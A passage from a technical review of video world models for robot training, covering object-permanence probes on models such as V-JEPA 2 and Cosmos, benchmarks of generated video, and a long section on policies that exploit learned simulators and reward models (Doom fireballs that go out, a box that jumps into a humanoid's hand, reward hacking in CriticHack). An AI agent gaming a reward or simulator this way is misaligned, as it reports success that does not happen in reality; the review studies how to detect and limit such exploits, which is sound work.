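Nam, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers*, introduced a method called DiffTrack that finds where a generator does this matching. In an attention layer, every token has a query and a key, each a list of d numbers, and it draws most of its information from tokens whose keys resemble its query. For a patch in the first frame with query q, DiffTrack gives each position x in a later frame the score

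C(x) = softmax( q · k_x / √d )

where k_x is the key at position x and the softmax turns the values into shares that add up to 1. The position with the highest score is the network's match for the patch.

The researchers generated 100 videos with CogVideoX-2B and compared the matches with paths from a separate point tracker. Queries and keys gave more accurate matches than the layers' output features. But an accurate match has little effect if the layer mostly attends to the prompt or to the same frame, so the researchers combined accuracy with how strongly a patch attends to its match and how much of its attention goes to other frames. The 20 best combinations of layer and denoising step all came from one of the 30 layers, and a few layers did most of the matching. Matching improved as the noise fell, then declined slightly near the end of denoising. In some other layers, patches attended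 strongly to the same position in every frame even when the object had moved, which resembles the fault that leaves a generated ball hanging in the air.

Nam and colleagues then used this finding to improve videos. They computed each denoising step twice, once normally and once with the attention between frames switched off in layers 13, 17 and 21. Switching it off degrades the motion, so they pushed the video away from the degraded prediction. Twenty-five people compared the videos, and the corrected ones got 85% of the votes on motion for CogVideoX-2B and 59% for the larger CogVideoX-5B.

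CogVideoX-2B matched points in real videos with an average accuracy of 46.3%, but a version fine-tuned to start from an image, as robot simulators do from a camera image, averaged 16.4%. Nam and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the model mainly preserve the first frame, with little movement.

DiffTrack can't show what happens to a covered mug, because it scores only the points that the tracker marks as visible.

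### The belief probe

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, built a test for hidden objects, which they call a belief probe. They applied it mainly to V-JEPA 2, whose predictor fills in the features of missing parts of a video. The test has four steps:

1. They render two videos of a ball moving across a textured background. The videos are identical up to a certain frame. After it, the ball continues in one video and is gone from the other, so the two differ only in the band along the ball's path.
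2. They remove the tokens of that band from this frame onwards and give the encoder the rest. The encoder's input is now the same for both videos.
3. The predictor fills in the features of the missing tokens. Its output ẑ is the model's prediction for the hidden region.
4. They run the encoder on each complete video to get the features that the region would have with the ball (z_present) and without it (z_absent), then check which of the two is closer to ẑ.

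The comparison uses the distance

e = ( ‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁ ) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

where the double bars again stand for the sum of absolute differences. If e is positive, the scene counts as "present". Suppose the two sets of features are 10 units apart, and the prediction is 20.0 units from the version without the ball and 20.3 from the version with it. Then e = −0.03, and the scene counts as "absent".

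A prediction could lie closer to z_present for reasons unrelated to the ball. As a control, Xie and Alanwar repeated the test without ever showing a ball. Every scene should then count as "absent", so any that counts as "present" reveals a bias in the test.

The table gives the share of 60 scenes that counted as "present", by time since the ball was last visible. ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g are the three sizes of V-JEPA 2, from smallest to largest.

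| Ball and model | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, ViT-L | 58% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Moving, ViT-H | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% |
| Moving, ViT-g | 98% | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| Moving, ViT-H, ball never shown | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Stationary, ViT-H | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% |
| Stationary, ViT-H, ball never shown | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| Stationary, copy of the last view | 92% | 80% | 98% | 98% |

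For ViT-H, the share for a moving ball falls from 92% to 0% within 0.27 seconds, the length of one token. The predictor keeps a stationary ball longer, but less reliably than copying the features from the last moment the ball was visible would. The first column is weak evidence for stationary balls, because 67% of the control scenes, which never had a ball, also counted as "present".

The encoder doesn't limit the model's performance in these scenes. A linear probe on its features detected a visible ball every time, even one with a radius of four pixels. When a box closed over the ball and moved away, a probe on the box's tokens still identified whether the ball was inside with 91% to 100% accuracy for the remaining 3.5 seconds of the clip. But when Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output for half a second after the box closed, it detected the ball in only 2%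 of scenes.

### A trace remains

The "absent" verdicts don't mean that all information about the ball is gone. For ViT-H, the average e drops from +0.014 to −0.030 in the first 0.27 seconds. This small change is enough to reverse nearly every verdict, but the control is much lower, at −0.094. Xie and Alanwar also measured how far the prediction lies along the line from "absent" to "present":

α = (ẑ − z_absent) · (z_present − z_absent) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖²

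An α of 0 corresponds to the world without the ball, and an α of 1 to the world with it. Half a second after the moving ball disappeared, α was 0.43 for the prediction, 0.14 for the control, and 0.87 for a copy of the last view. After subtracting the control value from both, the prediction retained about 40% of what copying would have kept, or (0.43 − 0.14)/(0.87 − 0.14).

Whether such a trace is useful depends on how an agent uses the prediction. The robot version of V-JEPA 2 compares plans by their distance to a goal image, and a weak trace may be too small to change which action it chooses. A network trained to look for the trace could probably use it. Xie and Alanwar did not test the robot version, which has its own predictor, so their result is a reason to test it but does not prove that it fails.

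### Masks and training data change the result

The predictor seems to fill the hidden region mostly from its immediate surroundings. When the researchers left the last four frames of the band visible, with the ball in them, the share of "present" verdicts rose only in the time slot next to those frames, from 0% to 15%. In the rest of the gap, the ball stayed missing even though the input showed it before and after.

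V-JEPA 2's training masks hide the same blocks in every frame, whereas the main test hides a band only after a certain moment. Xie and Alanwar therefore also hid a fixed block for the whole clip and let the ball roll into it. With the rest of the frame visible, 52% of scenes counted as "present" for ViT-H after 0.27 seconds, and at most 30% did later. When they also hid a random 90% of the remaining tokens, as in V-JEPA 2's training, ViT-H kept the ball in at least 87% of scenes for 1.1 seconds, while the other two model sizes still lost it within 0.3 seconds. ViT-H evidently can use earlier frames when it has little other information. However, it did worse when the rest of the frame was visible, as it usually is with a robot's camera.

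The effect of further training depended on the masks. After 20,000 steps on natural video with masks that often began partway through a clip, ViT-H's predictor kept a moving ball for 1.1 seconds and a stationary one until the end. But it tended to leave the moving ball where it was last seen. After 0.8 seconds, its prediction was closest to a stopped ball in 77% of scenes and to a moving one in 18%. Training ViT-L for another 16,000 steps with masks covering the whole clip had almost the opposite effect. It kept moving balls for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds but mostly lost stationary ones. V-JEPA 2's original training also used masks of this kind, so their shape alone can't explain why the released model loses the ball. Xie and Alanwar haven't isolated the cause.

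### Boxes, Cosmos and VideoMAE

A ball inside a moving box is a harder case because it moves while hidden. V-JEPA 2 almost always failed to keep track of it. ViT-H registered the ball as "present" in 5% of scenes when the box opened after half a second, and in none when it opened after two seconds.

Xie and Alanwar ran a similar test on Cosmos-Predict1-4B, an older NVIDIA model that predicts a video's tokens in order and gives each one a probability. They compared the log-probability of tokens that show a ball in the opened box with that of tokens that show an empty box. From this they subtracted the same difference for a control scene, in which a ball left the frame just as the box closed:

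memory = [log p(ball) − log p(empty)] in the test scene − [log p(ball) − log p(empty)] in the control scene

After a stationary box had been closed for about a second, this measure averaged +20.7 and was positive in 97% of 30 scenes. Each unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For a moving box, the measure averaged −2.7 and was positive in 53% of scenes, which is no better than chance.

The conclusion depends on the control. The control with the departing ball shows that Cosmos assigns a higher probability to a ball only because the scene contained one earlier, whether or not the ball is in the box. When the control is a box that never held a ball, the moving box scores +20.1, which makes Cosmos appear to keep track of the box's contents.

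VideoMAE kept almost nothing of the hidden ball. The large version reconstructed the biggest ball for 0.3 seconds, and the smaller versions didn't keep the ball at all. A control again prevented a mistake by showing that, with a ball of one flat colour, 73% to 100% of scenes in which the ball had never been visible still counted as "present". This happened because of how VideoMAE normalises flat patches, and giving the ball a chequered texture fixed it.

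### Training raises the score without the belief

Xie and Alanwar then trained ViT-H's predictor for 3,000 steps on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. This took less than an hour on one GPU. After training, the predictor counted a ball in a moving box as "present" in 100% of scenes, up from 5%, even when the box had been closed for almost three seconds. Both controls stayed at 0%. A high score is unsurprising because the same program rendered the training and test scenes, but the predictor still scored 85% to 97% with natural video as the background.

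The same training raised the model's accuracy on IntPhys, the benchmark of matched possible and impossible videos, from 84.2% to 93.3%. The researchers also trained other copies of the predictor on similar scenes without asking them to predict what was in the box. All of these copies improved on IntPhys, though none learned to keep a ball in a closed box, so the original gain is not clear evidence that learning about containers improved the model's general grasp of hidden objects.

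| Extra training for ViT-H | IntPhys accuracy | Moving ball "present" after 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 3% |
| Scenes with moving objects | 94.3% | 88% |
| Scenes in which nothing moves | 93.8% | 18% |
| Objects jump to random places in every frame | 88.7% | 58% |

The model trained on still scenes does almost as well on IntPhys as the one trained on moving objects, even though it usually loses a moving ball. The model trained on jumping objects keeps the ball more often but has a lower IntPhys score. Computing the IntPhys score differently reverses the order of these two models. A higher IntPhys score therefore isn't evidence that a model is better at keeping hidden objects.

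The jumping objects also reveal a weakness in the belief probe. After training on scenes in which no object stayed in place, the predictor still kept a hidden stationary ball in 88% to 100% of cases. It may simply have adapted to how the rendered scenes look and learned to copy what was last visible. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that the probe can't rule this out without scenes from a different rendering program.

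Training on containers may also make the predictor expect hidden objects too often. When the final frames showed that no ball was there, the trained predictor still put one in the gap before those frames in at least 65% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds. The researchers call what it learned a prior, a default assumption that the object is still there, which later evidence barely changes.

In an experiment with real hands, a predictor learned a shortcut, which was to expect a coin in any hand that had held one earlier. The researchers edited a coin onto an open palm in real videos, and the hand then closed and reopened. They trained the predictor on only two cases, one with a coin in the hand and one without. It then predicted a coin in every test in which the coin had been removed before the hand closed. The researchers then added clips with a removed coin to the training data, trained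 the encoder as well and mixed in rendered container scenes. The two final models made no such error on new clips from the datasets used in training, though only five of those clips included a removed coin. In 24 further cases from videos of magic tricks, they still predicted that the removed coin would be there 38% and 42% of the time. On IntPhys, they scored 27% and 31%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

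In the hand experiment, the encoder of the released V-JEPA 2 also lost most of the information about the coin. A probe detected the coin with 75% to 89% accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56% to 59% once it had closed (guessing would give 50%). If a robot's gripper hides a small object in the same way, improving the predictor alone won't recover the lost information.

### Does the prediction use the information?

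The belief probe reads a prediction but doesn't edit the state behind it. In *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, Liu and Chen (2026) edited the state of much simpler models, which receive the positions and speeds of two objects instead of video. They trained three types of network to predict eight frames from the previous eight, then used a probe to find the direction in the activations most associated with hidden objects. Removing that direction made predictions for hidden objects worse in all nine trained models.

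Removing the chosen direction raised the error by 0.0071 on average, but removing a matched random direction raised it by about 0.0085. For collisions, removing the direction associated with contact did more than twice the damage of removing a random one. The study therefore provides some evidence that these networks use a specific direction for contact, but not that they use one for hidden objects. Anyone who edits a "permanence direction" in a video model should run the same comparison with a random direction.

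### What happens in generated video

*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 video models by the videos they generate. Its benchmark, WROP, consists of 150 programs that each render many versions of a short scene. In 90 of them, an object passes behind something, disappears under a cover or moves inside a container. The other 60 test solidity, for example whether a ball stops at a hole that is too small. Each model receives the first half of a clip and a text prompt, then generates the second half. People compare the results of two models without knowing which model produced which.

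In one scene, three identical cups stand on a turntable, with a ball under the front cup. The turntable makes a half turn, which moves that cup to the back, where it should rise to reveal the ball. Seedance 2.5 turned the table correctly but lifted the cup that was now at the front, and the ball was under it. In another scene, three balls roll into a tunnel, and the video from Gemini Omni Flash ended with four. A check that only looks for a ball would pass both videos.

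Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3 tied for first place with an Elo rating of 1724. PWM-WROP, which Zhang and colleagues made by fine-tuning the smaller Cosmos 3 model on 1.5 million of their own clips, came third with 1680. The next-best model that directly continues a given video was Grok Imagine, with 1457. Under the Elo formula, PWM-WROP would be preferred to it in

1 / (1 + 10^(−(1679.5 − 1457.0)/400)) ≈ 78%

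of comparisons. This is promising but doesn't show how much the training helped, because the original Cosmos 3 model was not among the 14. PWM-WROP also had the advantage of having trained on scenes from the same 150 programs. The ranking itself is rough. It rests on 361 comparisons, and the raters judged the prompt and general motion as well as permanence. Half of the models edit the given frames instead of continuing them, so they can't properly show what happens next.

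Image similarity was again a poor predictor of human rankings. Gemini Omni Flash had a higher SSIM than PWM-WROP (0.937 versus 0.917), but people ranked it four places lower.

### When the camera looks away

An object can also leave the picture because the camera turns. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Memobench*, collected 360 clips, 196 rendered and 164 filmed, in which the camera turns away from an object while something is happening to it, then returns. An object detector looks for the object in each frame after the return. If there are n such frames and pᵢ is the detector's confidence in frame i, or 0 if it finds nothing, the reappearance score is

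S = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The best of ten models, HunyuanWorldPlay, scored 0.582. A detector that is 58% confident in every frame would give the same score, so it doesn't mean that the object came back in 58% of clips. The score also doesn't measure whether the object is in the right place or state.

A model can score well by barely moving the camera. LTX-Video came third with 0.330, but it hardly turned the camera, so the object often stayed in view the whole time. It also did best on yes-or-no questions about memory, with 57% correct, just ahead of HunyuanWorldPlay with 56%. A reappearance score therefore means little unless someone has checked that the object left the view.

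In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply this check by judging an object's final state only in videos where it left the view and came back clearly enough to assess. In one scene, a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away, so it should be on the bed when the camera returns. Across 9,600 videos from 23 models, returning objects tended to be in the same state as when they left the view. Like the trained V-JEPA 2 predictor that left a moving ball where it was last seen, the models tended to keep the object but not continue what was happening to it. Increasing Wan from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters lowered its score for the returning object's state from 0.66 to 0.62.

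Both benchmarks rely partly on vision-language models as judges. *World Observer* (2026) argues that such a judge can assess whether an object's reappearance looks natural but cannot determine where the object actually moved while out of view. Rendered scenes avoid this problem if the test compares the object's position in the generated video with its known position in the scene.

### What a robot would do wrongly

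Suppose a robot has to clear a mug from a table. Carrying it to a shelf works in 80% of attempts, both in reality and in the world model. Covering the mug with a box and then lifting the box achieves nothing in reality. But if the model loses hidden objects, the mug will be gone when the robot lifts the box, and this trick might succeed in 95% of simulated attempts. A policy trained in the model would learn to cover the mug instead of carrying it. The two policies form a reversed pair, like the careful grasp and the snatch.

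Planning can fail in less obvious ways. A planner may set a heavy pan down on a hidden glass because the model predicts that the space is free. If the robot has to fetch a mug from under one of two boxes, the model may predict an empty table whichever box the robot lifts, so the planner has no reason to choose the right one. If someone moves the box with the mug inside, a model that leaves objects where they were last seen would send the robot's hand to the old position. The shortcut from the coin experiment could make a robot carry on with a task after the mug has slipped from its grip.

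In 2024, the robotics company 1X reported that objects in its world model could disappear completely during an interaction. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), which describes a more recent model, warns that the gripper can hide objects from every camera and that prediction may fail if earlier images don't show the missing information. It suggests adding touch, force or depth sensors. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) reports that developers rarely train or evaluate robot policies on tasks with hidden objects. Ordinary robot tests may therefore not expose the problem.

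Another solution is to store hidden objects separately from the video. *SCOUT* (2026) describes a planner that reconstructs the likely hidden objects from colour and depth images and uses a learned model to predict how each action would move or reveal them. An engineer can inspect the list of objects directly, though the reconstruction may be wrong.

To test a simulator for this fault, an engineer needs three opening sequences: a box comes down over a mug, someone removes the mug before the box comes down, or there is never a mug. The robot then lifts the box with the same commands each time. A mug should appear only in the first case, and the second case tests for the shortcut from the coin experiment. Sliding the box before lifting it shows whether the mug moves with the box. The engineer should also vary how long the box stays down, including delays longer than the model's video input.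 While the input still includes frames showing the mug, the model can refer to them, but after that it has to rely on whatever it has stored.

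## Detecting agents that exploit the simulator

A policy that clears tables by hiding mugs under a box would earn a high simulated score, and nobody could detect the trick from the score alone. Researchers noticed a similar trick in one of the first agents trained entirely inside a learned model of a video game.

### Fireballs that went out

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent on a scene from the game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The agent earns a point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps (about a minute). One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and a second predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. Both networks learned from 10,000 games played with random actions. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a controller with 1,088 parameters using only the predictions.

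In early experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber noticed that the controller moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing during some rollouts. If a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that extinguished it. Neither tactic works in the real game. The controller also received the second network's internal memory as input, and they point out that this helped it find ways to manipulate the simulated game.

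Adding randomness made such tricks harder. The second network outputs a range of possible next frames, and a setting called temperature controls how widely the samples vary. The table gives average scores at five temperatures.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

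A random policy scores 210 in the real game, so at the two lowest temperatures, agents with nearly perfect simulated scores played the real game no better than chance. Randomness probably helps because a trick that depends on one precise response from the model stops working when the response varies. Too much randomness makes the simulated game too hard to learn from.

In the first row, at a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent had nothing to learn, so this row isn't evidence of a trick. Adding randomness did not remove the need for tests in the real game, because finding the best temperature required scores from it.

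*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) includes this case among 26 stories of unexpected behaviour. Some of the others took place in ordinary physics engines, including one in which hide-and-seek agents pushed a ramp through a wall. A programmer can fix that kind of bug in the engine's code. The usual repair for a learned simulator is more training data, because there is no faulty line of code to correct.

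### A box that jumps into the hand

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, made that repair on a real humanoid robot. They trained policies for three robots: an arm that pushes a T-shaped block, a four-legged robot that pushes a cube into a goal, and a humanoid that lifts a box by its soft handle. The policies learned from scratch without demonstrations to imitate, so nothing kept them close to recorded behaviour.

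The humanoid's world model was a 1.4-billion-parameter diffusion transformer trained on recordings of the robot. A small network supplied the reward based on whether each frame resembled frames that people had labelled as part of the task. The large world model generated the rollouts, and a second, much smaller one helped calculate updates to the policy.

The humanoid policy found two exploits. In one rollout, it moved the hand into a lifting pose, and the box jumped from the table into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed well away from the box, but the box slid towards it as if pulled by what the paper calls an "invisible force". The first exploit looks like it relies on a shortcut in the world model, which could predict the box's position from the hand's pose alone if a hand in that pose usually holds the box in the training clips. This explanation is a guess, since the researchers did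 not examine the network's activations.

They then ran the exploiting policies on the real robot and recorded the results. These recordings cover the movements that the model predicts wrongly. The team added them to the training data, fine-tuned the world model and fitted a new reward network. They did this seven times, collecting between 0.19 and 1.00 hours per round. These rounds supplied 4.4 of the final 20.9 hours of training data. People wearing headsets also steered the simulated robot to find situations that the model predicted badly.

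The table gives real successes out of ten attempts. The researchers ran PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in the same large world model with the same reward.

| Task | Amigo and colleagues' method | Imitating demonstrations | PPO | Trained only in the small world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the T-shaped block | 9 | not tested | 1 | 0 |
| Push the cube into the goal | 9 | 6 (cube only had to get near the goal) | 4 | 0 |
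| Lift the box | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

A policy trained from scratch in a video world model succeeded in eight of ten attempts on a real humanoid. This shows that the approach can work, but ten attempts are too few to show how well, since the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 44% and 97%. The paper also doesn't report a success rate on the real robot from before the seven rounds. Its evidence that the rounds helped comes from rollouts in which the repaired model no longer makes the box jump or slide. PPO's single success in the same model shows that removing known exploits doesn't guarantee a good policy.

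The last column suggests that a model's own uncertainty can be a poor indicator of its errors. The researchers drew eight predictions for each of 64 humanoid recordings and compared how much the predictions differed with how wrong they were. The ratio of spread to error was 0.67 for the large model and 0.28 for the small one, where 1 means the two are equal. The small model's predictions agreed with one another far more than their accuracy justified.

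### Three faults behind the same high score

When the box jumps into the hand, the reward network correctly gives the frame a high score, because the frame shows a held box. The error is in the predicted dynamics. A flawed reward can produce an equally high score, either by misleading the policy or by changing the generator.

**A wrong reward model.** *CriticHack* (2026) isolates reward model errors by training policies in a conventional simulator, where the dynamics are correct. The robot had to open a drawer near another object that it could open by mistake. Before reinforcement learning, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and failed by acting on the wrong object in 14.1%. Both rates rose in all five training runs that used a learned reward model called Robometer. Five more runs based the reward on the simulator's own record of task completion. Success rose at least as much, but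 wrong-object failures did not. All ten runs used the same task, layout and optimiser, so the reward model caused the extra failures.

An agent can exploit even a fairly accurate reward model. Liu and colleagues tested one on 500 simulator videos, and it accepted 24 of the 224 failures as successes. A policy that always failed would therefore seem to succeed in about 11% of attempts, even if every frame were correct. Reinforcement learning could raise that share by favouring the kinds of failure that the reward model accepts.

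Sometimes the flaw is in the reward's design, and an agent can exploit it even if every predicted frame is correct. When Amigo and colleagues trained the four-legged robot with PPO in short episodes, the policy repeatedly approached the cube and backed away, collecting one point at a time. Pushing the cube into the goal would have earned 10 points.

**A generator trained against a flawed reward.** Developers also use reinforcement learning on video generators themselves. The generator makes several videos from one prompt, a reward model rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, did this with robot videos and two general-purpose reward models, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex. They describe four ways in which bad videos earned good scores:

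| Fault in the video | Score |
|---|---|
| Blur, shadow or an obstruction hides a physical defect | 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality |
| The robot hardly moves | 2.76 out of 5 for matching the prompt |
| The background becomes simpler, which leaves less to get wrong | 0.80 out of 1 for visual quality |
| The motion breaks physical laws | 3 out of 5 for physics |

These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The first video scored only 0.35 out of 1 for matching its prompt, and the last scored 1 out of 5, the lowest mark. The rewards also stayed within a narrow range during training. The examples show that the reward models fail to detect serious faults, but they don't show that training made those faults more common.

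Li and colleagues also collected 60 clips that deserved no reward because the task failed or the outcome was not visible. Both reward models gave all 60 a positive score, but the scale runs from 1 to 5, so every score is positive. This kind of training only compares videos with one another, so the scores do harm when a failure ranks above a success.

Their alternative uses a vision-language model that first describes the video without seeing the instruction, so that it is less likely to report what was requested instead of what happened. It then checks each requirement of the task and combines three ratings, for the task (T), physics (P) and visual quality (V):

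R = (0.70 T + 0.20 P + 0.10 V)(0.5 + 0.5 P)

If the robot should place a cube but never touches it, T is 0. With plausible physics (P = 1) and slightly degraded images (V = 0.8), the video still gets a reward of 0.28. One of the paper's examples has exactly this score. A generator could reliably get such rewards by showing a robot that does nothing. A final rule therefore sets the reward to zero when the task has clearly failed or the outcome can't be verified. With one vision-language model, this rule reduced undeserved rewards from 48 to 0 of the 60 clips, and wrongly withheld rewards from 3 to 0 of 20 clips that showed progress.

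The team developed the system over 16 versions using these same clips, which were labelled automatically, so the result is probably inflated. Training with the new reward raised three generators' scores on questions about robot videos by 0.8 to 3.1 points. Li and colleagues note that they still need matched training runs to compare rewards, and that gains on video benchmarks don't establish better robot control.

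Even a perfect version of this reward would be wrong for a simulator, because it favours videos that show the task completed, and a simulator has to show failure when the actions fail. The conflict did not arise in this study because the generators received a first frame and a text prompt, not a list of robot actions. But if a developer later converts such a generator into an action-driven simulator, it may keep a bias towards showing success.

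### Replaying the actions to find the fault

An engineer can tell these faults apart by saving the actions from high-scoring rollouts and replaying them on the real robot from the same starting position, or in a conventional simulator if they might be dangerous. The robot should repeat the saved actions exactly, because a policy that reacts to real camera images may choose different ones. The reward model then rates both the predicted and the real videos, and a person checks what each video shows.

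| Fault | Predicted video | Real video | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dynamics | Shows success | Shows failure | The reward model rates both correctly |
| Wrong reward model | Shows failure | Shows failure | The reward model rates both as successes |
| Generator trained against a flawed reward | Shows success or hides the outcome | Shows failure | The generator's version from before that training predicts the failure |

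More than one fault may be present, so it helps to measure their sizes. Let S_model be the success rate that the reward model reports for the predicted videos, S_replay the rate it reports for the real ones, and S_real the true rate. Then

S_model − S_real = (S_model − S_replay) + (S_replay − S_real)

Suppose a policy always uses the snatch, which succeeds 85% of the time in the world model and 20% in reality. Suppose also that the reward model rates the predicted videos correctly but makes errors on real videos at the rates that Liu and colleagues measured. The reward model would then classify about 28% of the real attempts as successes. Of the 65-point gap, 57 points (85 − 28) would come from the dynamics and 8 (28 − 20) from the reward model.

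The first bracket can also contain reward errors that occur only on generated images, for instance because blur hides a dropped mug, so a person should watch some of the predicted videos. A replay can also fail even when the agent hasn't exploited the simulator, because the robot isn't correcting small deviations as it normally would. Replaying saved actions from ordinary grasps known to work shows how often that happens.

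### A planner and a half-open door

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that chose a sequence of actions because the model mispredicted its outcome. A simulated robot arm had to open a door. The planner compared thousands of action sequences by how close their predicted outcomes came to a goal image. The researchers converted the winning prediction back into a picture, which showed the door open. When the arm carried out the actions, the door stopped halfway. The model had given a worse rating to a demonstrated sequence that does open the door.

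The door was one of 112 short tasks with known solutions. The planner brought both the object and the hand to their goals in 45 of them. In all 67 failures, the model rated at least one of the planner's candidates as highly as the known solution or higher. The model gave the known solutions a cost of 0.58, when it should have been 0, and gave the planner's chosen plans a cost of 0.32.

To find out whether the predictions or the cost formula were at fault, Jia and colleagues applied the same formula to the actual outcomes in the conventional simulator. It separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.94 on those outcomes, but only 0.54 on the predicted ones, barely better than guessing. The problem was therefore the predicted dynamics rather than the formula. The errors were often minor. In 35 of the 67 failures, the object reached its goal and only the hand was out of place.

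A planner is drawn to such errors because it picks the best of many estimates. Suppose N candidates are equally good and the model's errors in rating them are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The winner then looks better than it is by about

σ √(2 ln N)

This planner tried 4,500 candidates per task, for which the formula gives 4.1σ. Four times as many would give 4.4σ. The formula is only a guide, because a real planner concentrates its search on promising candidates. In the experiment, a search four times as large lowered the predicted cost in 108 of the 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. With a second world model, successes rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.

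Many plans fail without exploiting the simulator. In a task with a T-shaped block, the model ranked the known solution above every recorded candidate in 17 of 20 failures, so the planner had never tried a good enough plan, and more search helped. But when the researchers stored the same model's weights with only 6 bits each, the share of failures caused by misprediction rose from 22% to 80%. Engineers who compress a world model to save memory should therefore test the compressed version.

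Watching the predicted video may not reveal the error. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a sharp predicted video shows an arm reaching its target, but the same action misses in the true simulation. They measured decision quality by regret, where 0 is the best available action and 1 is the average for random choice. In a block-pushing task, the 22% of decisions whose predicted videos had the most accurate pixels were worse than the rest, with an average regret of 0.49 compared with 0.26.

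### Signs to watch during training

Replaying actions on a real robot takes time, so an engineer needs to know when to do it. Three signs that a policy may be exploiting the simulator can appear during training, and some are supported by stronger evidence than others.

The best-supported sign that an agent is exploiting the simulator is that simulated return (the total reward per attempt) keeps rising while real return stalls or falls. This happened when Princeton researchers trained policies for too long in their PlayWorld simulators. The Doom scores show how large the gap between simulated and real return can become, though a steady gap is less worrying than a growing one.

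With only 20 real attempts per test, however, a drop of less than about 30 points from a success rate near 50% could easily be chance. A problem can also occur without lowering return. In *CriticHack*, true success rose along with wrong-object failures, so an engineer who tracked only success would have missed the failures. Counting each type of failure separately would have revealed them.

Objects that move without contact are the most direct sign of wrong dynamics. The evidence is individual cases, mainly the humanoid's box and, as a related case, the Doom fireballs that went out. An engineer can track the gripper and the object in predicted frames and flag any rollout in which the object starts to move while the gripper is, say, more than two centimetres away. Objects that roll or are pushed by another object will cause false alarms. The check will also miss errors that involve contact,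 such as a snatch in which the fingers touch the mug but would not have held it.

*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) trains a network to give a more general warning. The network takes eight predicted frames and the robot's actions, and estimates how far the frames would differ from a real recording in appearance, depth, motion and image quality. People judged 18 of 50 test clips to be hallucinated. If errors are that common, it is more useful to check whether they are becoming more frequent among the highest-scoring rollouts than to raise an alarm for each one.

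The third sign is that simulated successes come mostly from actions that are rare in the recordings. In the snatch example, snatches make up 2% of the recordings but 59% of simulated successes once the policy uses them in half its attempts. The best evidence that rarity matters comes from Kim and colleagues, who varied how many training clips departed from a default action. Average regret was 0.13 when 25% of clips did so, 0.26 at 5%, and 0.69 at 0.5%. Comparing 128 candidate actions instead of 16 improved decisions at 5% but not at 0.5%. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) likewise found that models trained on expert demonstrations often show the wrong motion, or broken images, for actions experts don't take.

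Rare behaviour can be legitimate, because reinforcement learning is supposed to find new behaviour. When Amigo and colleagues' four-legged robot lost sight of the cube, it backed away and turned in a full circle to look for it, whereas the imitation policy only moved backwards. The new search also worked on the real robot. Common actions aren't always safe either, since ordinary movements in an unusual order misled the planners that Tian and colleagues tested. The engineer should therefore count short sequences of actions as well as single ones, and replay the rare successes before rejecting them.

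Counting can also show where to collect more data before a policy finds the gap. Kim and colleagues tested ways of choosing 300 clips to add at the lowest coverage. Regret fell from 0.73 to 0.29 when they recorded the missing actions, and to 0.34 when they recorded the actions that the model ranked best. The second method is the closest to running an exploiting policy on the robot. Recording the cases where the model was most uncertain reduced regret to 0.38, no better than recording more of the usual behaviour. However, their planner chose one action per scene from a set, and gaps are much harder to count in a humanoid's movements. For humanoids, training a policy to exploit the model may be a more practical way to find the gaps.

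*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, recommends this kind of test for any simulator used to train policies. The test checks whether a policy can exploit visual artefacts, loopholes in the reward, false contacts or mistakes about when an attempt ends. According to the survey, a simulator that can be exploited in any of these ways is unsafe for training policies autonomously, but may still be useful for ranking them over short tasks or adding to their training data.

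## Limiting exploitation during training and planning

Developers usually train policies in simulators that can be exploited, and they try to limit the damage by changing where rollouts start, how much a simulated success counts, or what recordings the world model learns from. One remedy is to run exploiting policies on the real robot and add the recordings to the training data, as Amigo and colleagues did with their humanoid. The other remedies differ widely in how much real data they need and in how well researchers have isolated their effects.

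### Anchoring, restarting and refreshing

*WoVR*, published in February 2026, combines three remedies. It trains a VLA policy by reinforcement learning inside Wan2.2, a 5-billion-parameter video generator that the researchers adapted to accept robot actions as input.

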